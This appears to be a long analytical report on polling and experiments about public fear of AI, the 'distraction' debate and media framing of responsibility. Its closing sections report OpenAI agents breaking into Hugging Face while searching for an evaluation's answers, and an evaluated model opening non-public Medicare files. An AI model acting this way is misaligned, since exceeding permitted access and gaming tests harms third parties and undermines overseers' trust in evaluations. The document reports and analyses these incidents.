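Seventy-four per cent also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none, and only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. This is compatible with the Politico finding that about half of Americans think the leaders' warnings are sincere, because people can believe that the leaders are worried about AI and still doubt that they can handle it safely.

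Landymore concluded from the Politico poll that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the results don't establish that. Someone who distrusts the companies may fear AI regardless of their warnings, because she expects them to build something dangerous and mislead her about it. Distrust could therefore increase fear while making the companies' warnings less persuasive.

Support for regulation seems to depend less on fear of extinction than many campaigners assume. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. So at least 13 per cent wanted the standards without being concerned about survival.

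### The same question over several years

None of these polls shows whether Americans are becoming more afraid, because each pollster asked a different question. The pollster YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
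| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The April 2023 figure comes from a sample of 20,810 adults, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). In November 2023, YouGov asked 1,989 people. The sample at the end of 2024 was 1,110, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, so the fall from 46 to 36 per cent was almost certainly real. In mid-2025 YouGov reported that concern had risen since March, from 37 to 43 per cent according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site about long-term risks.

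The fall in concern does not fit well with the idea that warnings from AI companies steadily frighten the public. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May 2023, between the first two polls, and executives kept warning people through 2024. Concern may have fallen because tens of millions of people had started using chatbots for homework and emails and found them less frightening than the headlines suggested. It might have fallen further without the warnings, but nobody can check that.

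The April 2023 reading may also have been unusually high. YouGov asked the question less than two weeks after the open letter of March 2023, when the press was full of talk about runaway machines. People may worry more for a few weeks after a burst of news and then turn to other things. If so, the autumn 2026 polls would also overstate how worried Americans usually are, because news organisations tend to pay for polls about a subject while it is in the news.

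The question has weaknesses. A commenter in the online discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that "how concerned" is ambiguous, since some people may answer based on how likely extinction is and others based on how bad it would be. According to YouGov, its April 2023 survey asked the question after two others. Earlier questions can affect how people answer later ones. YouGov also found then that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

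Results from a differently worded question cannot be added to the series. A separate YouGov survey found 41 per cent of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The survey also found 84 per cent concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

Quinnipiac has asked Americans the same question about AI repeatedly, into autumn 2026, although it concerns daily life and not extinction. In April 2025, 44 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share had risen to 55 per cent by March 2026, when Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone, and was 53 per cent six months later. It barely changed over those six months despite the announcement of Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow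 down.

The large increase came before all of that. Over the same eleven months, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's table of repeated questions. Ordinary economic worry explains the change in mood at least as well as fear of superhuman machines does. But the events of 2026 might have made people more afraid of extinction without changing what they expected from AI at home and at work, and Quinnipiac's daily-life question would not show that.

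### Why polls cannot tell what frightened people

A man who watches the news one evening in September 2026 might hear about the Hugging Face break-in, the resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's essay. If he tells a pollster the next day that he is very concerned, the pollster can't know which item worried him, and the man may not know either.

The companies' words are also hard to separate in principle from the real events. The public learned much of what it knows about the Hugging Face attack from reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators it worked with. When a company discloses that its own system did something alarming, it is both reporting an incident and talking about danger. Journalists then usually give the most space to the alarming parts.

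YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden ten-point jump in the share of people in Britain who named AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had been asking for six years. ChatGPT had recently become popular, and the extinction statement had just come out. YouGov mentioned both, but its survey could not separate their effects. In a small American survey cited by Longterm Wiki, the share of adults who mentioned AI without prompting as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9 per cent in December 2022 to 12.3 per cent in April 2023, before the statement came out. That period included both the first months of ChatGPT and the open letter.

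Public fear could also be causing executives' worried talk. If Gary Marcus is right that the companies aimed their talk of slowing down at a public that had already turned against AI, executives sound worried partly because the public is afraid. Fear measured in polls would then rise along with such talk even if the talk had frightened nobody.

A poll can give some evidence of a big announcement's effect if the announcement comes partway through the interviews, because researchers can compare people who answered before and after it. Amodei published his essay on 12 September and Public First began interviewing on the 13th, so everyone in the Politico poll answered afterwards. Even a before-and-after comparison could not have separated the effect of his essay from the effects of the coverage and whatever else happened that weekend.

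### What people read

Experiments can separate these causes because the researchers decide who reads what. University of Zurich researchers have used random assignment to test whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. The study by Hou and colleagues addresses fear more directly. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 815 responses from people who understood what they had read.

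Four randomly assigned groups read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what services like Netflix and Amazon show their customers). For each subject, one group read a version that described the technology in human terms, and the other read a plainer version with the same content. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who was responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether AI would replace workers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society.

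The human-like wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes and used Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit two explanations. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the results would be ten times as likely if the wording had changed people's views as if it had not. When the researchers combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 outcomes. It was inconclusive for the other, whether AI could match human teachers.

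This is good evidence against the common complaint that AI companies mislead the public just by using verbs like "think" and "decide". But it covers only part of the creator framing. Both versions of the language-model text included the claim that nobody fully understands these systems, so comparing them can't show that claim's effect. Neither version included the claim that AI would surpass people or escape their control. Hou and colleagues also tested only a single session, and they accept that small effects could build up over years of reading similar language.

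A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic dangers, including a passage suggesting that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power. The excerpts changed some views much more clearly. People thought less well of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and became less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37).

A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence is that views changed at all, so an enormous factor can go with a modest change. The result on losing control of AI, which is closest to what the companies warn about, was inconclusive, and the articles did not seem to change whom people blamed for harm. This part of the study also had no comparison group. Hou and colleagues compared the same people before and after reading, so some of the change might have happened anyway if they had read something neutral and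 answered the questions twice. Participants also read several pages carefully because they would be tested on them, which is not how most people come across a warning from Sam Altman.

The paper also claims strong evidence that people described chatbots in more human terms after reading about the dangers. But the Bayes factor it reports for this is only 2.671, which most statisticians would call weak.

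The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested whether a plain definition would make AI seem less like a mind. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey of 250 people. Each person rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of five short definitions and rated the statements again. Only 21 per cent said their understanding of AI had changed.

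Two of the definitions worked best. One called AI a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. The other was similar but added that AI has no awareness or consciousness like a human's. After reading them, people were more likely to see AI as something that detects patterns and less likely to focus on it as conscious. This fits quite well with Hou and colleagues' results, since in both studies people responded to what a text told them about AI, while changing only the tone did very little.

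The pilot had no comparison group that read nothing, so some of the change may have come from answering the same nine questions twice. It also did not measure fear. Someone can believe that AI has no consciousness and still think it could kill people, as a virus can. FrameWorks later ran much larger experiments with comparison groups, in which 7,867 people took part between July 2022 and March 2023. These experiments dealt mainly with bias in AI, and the fieldwork started before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

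### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions.

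*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose a probability range on their phones. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

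The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. Describing this as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent exaggerates the change, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them.

Newcomers' estimates rose the most. Among the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Their average rose by 12 points, compared with 3 points among those who had already heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher probability, and two gave a lower one.

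That pattern is plausible, since people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But it doesn't mean that knowing about AI makes people calm. In YouGov's poll at the end of 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents.

The study is weak evidence about the general public. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are already interested, and this audience's average estimate was about 50 per cent before the talk, compared with 16 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison audience that heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their answers out of politeness or because others seemed to agree, although the poll was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator reported the results,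 and they acknowledge most of these problems.

Soares also doesn't run an AI company. He wants companies to stop building superhuman AI, so his warning may affect people differently from one by somebody who is selling it. The study suggests that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers by several points, but it can't show how long the change lasts or what effect Altman would have.

### Frightening people and moving them to act

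A warning can make people more afraid without making them act. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

Campaigners have tried to find out why. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 short messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. On average, each person saw each message three or four times.

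The themes of jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked lowest. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and care more about things they can connect to their own lives. They say they have no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

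This test ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure fear. A mother may worry about extinction and still choose the message about her daughter's chatbot, because she can picture herself writing to a politician about that. Even the lowest-ranked theme may be fairly persuasive on its own. With only three messages on each theme, one weak message can lower a theme's ranking a lot. The mental-health theme did poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. Most of the researchers work for campaign or policy groups, and they wanted to know what would mobilise people.

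The researchers compared their results with Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the famous statement and open letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The researchers note that search data are volatile, but this is another sign that a specific death moves people more than a general warning from an executive.

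Their paper discusses an awkward exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which did affect public opinion about nuclear war, a danger to all of humanity. They explain that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many viewers remembered the Second World War. If that is right, an extinction warning should become more persuasive once a real event makes it imaginable. There had been no such event involving AI when they ran their survey in 2025.

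Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a small test from July 2026, in which focus groups reacted moment by moment to scripts in favour of regulating AI. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women were in separate groups. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who ran the companies, were warning about it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

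For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious took out the three executives and described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had a sizable persuasive effect, and people stopped treating the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Some mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

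If that is right, the companies' accidents may have frightened people more than their speeches did. But the evidence is thin, because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random and its summary contains no scores or group sizes. The second script also made other changes, admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replacing the argument that AI makes people stupid with the argument that it dehumanises them. News coverage of Hugging Face grew between the rounds, although most participants had apparently missed it.

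Participants in the first round supported the six specific policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were reluctant about "more regulation" as an idea but more willing to accept particular rules.

### Who gives the warning

Because Engagious used three executives together, its conservative groups may have rejected the argument for different reasons. Some may have disliked Altman, some may have thought Musk was exaggerating, and some may have distrusted any executive who asks the government to restrain him. The groups also didn't hear the warning from a scientist or an official, so a conservative unmoved by Amodei might have been just as unmoved by Geoffrey Hinton.

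None of the studies described here changed the speaker while keeping the words the same. To measure the speaker's effect, researchers would randomly assign people to read the same paragraph about the danger of AI, attributed to the head of an AI company, an academic with no commercial interest in AI, or a government official. A fourth group would read nothing about danger, to show how worried people already are. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups would require roughly 1,600 people in each.

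The result is hard to guess. Three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in AI executives, so people might well believe the academic more. But an executive who says his product may be dangerous can seem to speak against his own interests, which may make him more believable. He would probably lose that advantage with people who first read that warnings help to sell AI, which the researchers could test by adding a fifth group.

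## Does it draw attention away from harms AI already does?

Executives' warnings could do damage even if they frighten nobody, by drawing attention away from present harms. This worry predates ChatGPT. Some of the experts interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing current issues. One, a humanities scholar, said that vivid images made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this did not make it the greatest risk.

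### The charge

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to study AI ethics at Google, made the accusation in June 2023 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that she regarded the extinction story as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI. That month, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking the debate about what regulation should fix. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in a 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

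The most ambitious version of this argument came from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Tobacco firms sowed doubt about harm they were already causing, while AI firms, on Kayser-Bril's account, point to harm that may come later. A story about the end of civilisation makes a biased hiring program look trivial and suggests that only the makers of such powerful machines can control them.

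Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. When Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and talking about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. None of the executives who asked for a pause took one. He also accuses Musk of using the same trick in 2013, when Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California. He thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and carried on with it than that they held a secret meeting like the one in 1953.

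The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because doubt protected cigarette sales directly, while a company that says its product might kill everyone is inviting governments to restrict it. Swoboda and colleagues call this a risky strategy for that reason. Meta doesn't fit the theory well either. Kayser-Bril reports that when Meta was accused in court of designing addictive products, its experts argued, as the tobacco industry had, that the evidence was too weak. If talk of extinction were the best defense against such complaints, Meta would have had good reason to use it, but it says less about danger than its rivals do. Meta has also found the distraction argument useful. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, complained in 2023 that speculative predictions might crowd out "proximate challenges".

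Swoboda and colleagues also cite OpenAI whistleblowers who told American regulators in 2024 that the company's agreements stopped employees from reporting safety risks. They take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. The complaint is weaker evidence than they think, because a company following the strategy Kayser-Bril describes would also speak freely about distant dangers while keeping its staff quiet about near ones.

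The charge combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence. If extinction is in the news for a week, readers may come to care less about fraud, and an editor may drop a story about a faulty benefits program to make room. A foundation may move a grant from research on bias to research on runaway AI, and a member of parliament may spend time on superintelligence that she had set aside for facial recognition. Any of these could happen without the others, so an experiment on readers can't show whether editors, foundations or legislators changed their priorities.

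### What readers think afterwards

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from the harms AI already does. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 (1 February) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (21 May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 British people, and Study 3 (13 June) had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through the website Prolific and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

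Each study randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw five about AI's immediate harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. The control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different topics in the same tone.

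In Study 1, people then rated whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, particular harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how the answers of people who saw the extinction headlines differed from the control group's.

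| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
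| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. Testing that many will produce some low P values by luck, so they adjusted the values upwards.

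The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but nearly all of them rose slightly. Only one of these increases, in Study 1, was clearly larger than chance would explain. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

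The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that harms such as bias and misinformation would matter less if they happened. This is close to what the critics predicted. The adjusted P value narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The larger Study 3 didn't find the fall again, so chance is the most likely explanation. But half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so the studies tested somewhat different populations.

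The experiments are good evidence that reading alarming headlines once doesn't make people dismiss present harms, but they provide little evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. They also measured beliefs, which don't compete with each other the way demands on attention do. A woman can rate both fraud and extinction nine out of ten and have time to write to her senator about only one. Hoes and Gilardi also compared people who read the extinction headlines with people who read no headlines, so they didn't test what happens when stories about extinction replace stories about bias. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

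Even so, the results impressed Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and one of the best-known critics of AI hype. He wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out. Freire and colleagues think the findings count against a simple version of the argument but don't settle whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also cite researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

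### What the newspapers cover

In June 2023, a writer on a University of Nottingham blog searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found more than 2,000. That number means little without a count of the articles about AI's other dangers.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the AI model GPT-4o to identify the negative effects that each article reported. More than 8,000 articles (50.6 per cent) reported societal risks, mostly economic damage, deception and political manipulation, and 32.9 per cent reported legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. About 1,200 articles (7.24 per cent) reported existential risks.

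Their method was rough. GPT-4o often put harms in different categories than human readers did, so the researchers kept only the six of their twelve categories that it identified reasonably well. They could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and missing pages. Errors of this size could move the 7 per cent up or down by a few points, but are very unlikely to turn it into a majority.

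The 7 per cent figure also covers the whole period at once. It shows that the extinction story didn't dominate the news, but not whether editors dropped other stories to make room for it. To test for distraction, researchers would need the monthly share of articles on bias or fraud before and after May 2023, when the heads of the big laboratories signed the statement on extinction.

In a separate paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a different list of risks to articles from six of these countries. They found that American outlets with different politics meant different things by unsafe AI. Left-leaning outlets wrote about ChatGPT's weak guardrails and about cases like that of Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because facial recognition software had flagged her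 as a carjacking suspect. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about machines that might wipe out humanity, but even they wrote most often about misuse, including the fear that the government would make AI "woke". The two papers draw on much the same collection of articles, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Topic counts also don't show who is speaking. Nielsen (2024), then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, wrote that research on AI coverage largely supports Gebru's complaints. He said industry sources tend to lead the coverage, and journalists often take claims about what AI can do or might one day do at face value. An article about lost jobs that relies on a chief executive's forecast would count as coverage of a present harm, even though the company supplied its facts and tone.

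### Money and research

The largest sum of money in this dispute went to people who worry about extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023, received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that criticises one of the main arguments for that risk. Journalists reported the gift in 2024, but the institute may have received it some time earlier.

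An early attempt to track funding on both sides, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on, came out in late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted being closer to the people who worry about extinction. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after a spring of extinction headlines, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms also held steady or rose.

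Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so these figures came too early to show a lasting change. The Ford grant was also less than a four-hundredth of what the Future of Life Institute received. But the larger gift drew money away from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work, and someone who wants to prevent human extinction would probably not have spent the money on reducing bias in mortgage software.

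*Whose Safety?* (2026) has better and more recent figures on research. It classifies the papers that AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 34, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282, or 6.4 per cent. They grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Over the same six years, papers on AI ethics, which deal mostly with present harms, rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of accepted papers.

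If safety research had drawn researchers away from ethics, the ethics share of conference papers should have fallen, and it didn't. The conferences were accepting about three times as many papers by 2025, so both subjects could grow without either taking from the other. A critic can object that interest in AI's effects on society grew enormously after 2022, and that ethics research might have taken a bigger share if safety had not become so fashionable. That objection can't be tested by counting papers, because it concerns papers that were never written. Much of what researchers call safety work is also about present products, such as stopping a chatbot from helping a burglar, so the number of safety papers overstates the effort going into research on extinction risk.

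### Lawmakers' time

Distraction would probably do the most damage if it affected politicians' agendas, because a legislature can pass only so many bills in a session. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit on AI safety that concentrated on catastrophic dangers. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later sided with the critics, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

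Parliamentary speeches give a broader picture of what politicians talk about than a single summit does, and governments tend to use international meetings for dangers that cross borders. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1 per cent of the total even in 2026, but they became more common while executives were warning about superintelligence.

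This is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction pushed jobs off the agenda. But Chueri and Törnberg studied work, so their figures can't show whether politicians neglected police surveillance or biased software. They also counted the responses politicians proposed. Of these, 55.2 per cent supported adopting and investing in AI, 21.8 per cent supported regulation and restriction, 20.6 per cent supported training, and only 2.3 per cent supported compensation for people who lose out.

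*Regulating AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in how American state committees on AI described its benefits and risks. The risks they raised were ordinary ones, such as leaked data, misuse, overreliance and lost jobs, but they discussed these in much less depth than the benefits. For agriculture, they mentioned no risks.

In both studies, the promise of growth competed with AI's present harms for politicians' time. The creator framing may still deserve some of the blame, because a company that claims to be building the most powerful technology in history gives governments a reason to invest quickly, whether or not it also mentions extinction. Critics may therefore be right that the companies' talk distracts lawmakers, but the cause may be the claims about power rather than the warnings of extinction. Neither study tested why politicians favoured investment, and they may have done so without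 the framing, since they liked to announce new industries long before AI.

### Whether one worry helps another

Defenders of the warnings also argue that concern about one AI danger strengthens concern about the rest. A *Nature* editorial had told people to stop talking about doomsday, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds by challenging the idea that anyone has to choose between short-term and long-term risks. Its author used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Swoboda and colleagues go further and say that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now, because it makes people consider all the ways AI could go wrong. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

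They break the distraction argument into steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, give executives more influence, and prompt public debate and bills about the future. Those effects would then have to crowd out attention to present harms. They reply that ChatGPT better explains the investment, that executives already dominated policy debates in other industries, and that politicians kept passing laws about present problems. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed mainly at catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported".

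Their point about ChatGPT also weakens their own case. If a startling new product made people worry about both extinction and bias, the two worries would rise together even if neither increased the other.

There is little evidence that concern about extinction and concern about present harms help each other. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, but in the third study the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. If safety research strongly boosted ethics research, the share of ethics papers should have risen, but it hardly changed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The case for mutual benefit is stronger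 in politics. Narayanan thinks the two camps, though generally unwilling to cooperate, have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers.

Sometimes people do have to choose between reducing present harms and reducing existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing prejudice from a model's training data may help only with the first, so an engineer who spends a month on one has a month less for the other. These choices can also harm people who had little say in them. *Whose Safety?* reports that papers on racial harm rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 but stayed at 5 to 7 per cent of ethics papers, while safety research boomed. The four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research carried only 30 papers on racial harm, out of 3,307 on safety and ethics.

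## When an AI system does harm, who is held responsible?

In September 2026, Australians learned that software from OpenAI had opened files on a government health website without permission. SBS News' headline, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), was typical. An editor could also have written "OpenAI lost control of its software during a test", and readers would have blamed the company rather than the agent.

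Freire and colleagues suggest that active verbs encourage readers to see the grammatical subject as acting on purpose. Critics worry that saying an agent "went rogue" or "escaped" makes the machine the culprit, and makes the company that built and ran it look like a bystander or even a victim. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on psychological vocabulary for AI, argues that rules describing agents as deciding and understanding spread accountability onto a "non-existent subject". A court can't fine a program, so the victim gets no compensation unless a person or company pays.

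### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to an investigation by the research institute METR (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills, and the models searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers.

OpenAI (2026) titled its statement of 21 July "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" and closed it with a quotation from the head of Hugging Face, who was "grateful for the collaboration". Anyone who read only the title might think that an outsider had attacked both companies, but in the text OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. Even there, "the models" is the grammatical subject of almost every description of a harmful act, while "we"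 is the subject when the statement describes investigating, notifying people and strengthening protections. OpenAI used "we" in one paragraph to explain that it had run the test without its usual safeguards, but in another it wrote that the safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", which leaves out who made the decision.

Journalists called the AI "rogue", a word OpenAI did not use in that statement. Forlini (2026), for example, used it in the title *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and a photo caption in the article adds that the agents "escaped its control". An earlier article by Fortune (2026) defended the machines under the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task" and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". People talk this way about a child who has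 broken a window. If neither the agent nor the company meant any harm, readers may decide that nobody is to blame.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published on the same day as Forlini's article, instead began by reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Both articles drew on a technical report that OpenAI had just published. According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI was probably not trying only to blame its agents, since it published evidence that it had missed the warnings.

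### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

On 18 June, a model that OpenAI was evaluating reached non-public files on a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly available email address. OpenAI said its review had found no sign that the model had opened patient records. "Our models took actions we did not intend," a spokesperson said, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

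Australian officials used more vivid language than OpenAI did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office wrote that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated government websites", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese told reporters that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The American headline of Compton (2026), *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, used the milder verb "accessed", but the agent was still the subject of that verb. Albanese also criticised OpenAI, saying he was deeply disappointed that it had taken so long to alert the government.

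On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said. "We are sorry." He then mostly expressed regret for the delay, saying that the company's response was not good enough and that it should have told the people affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said of the breach itself that AI agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here", a statement that leaves out who was using them.

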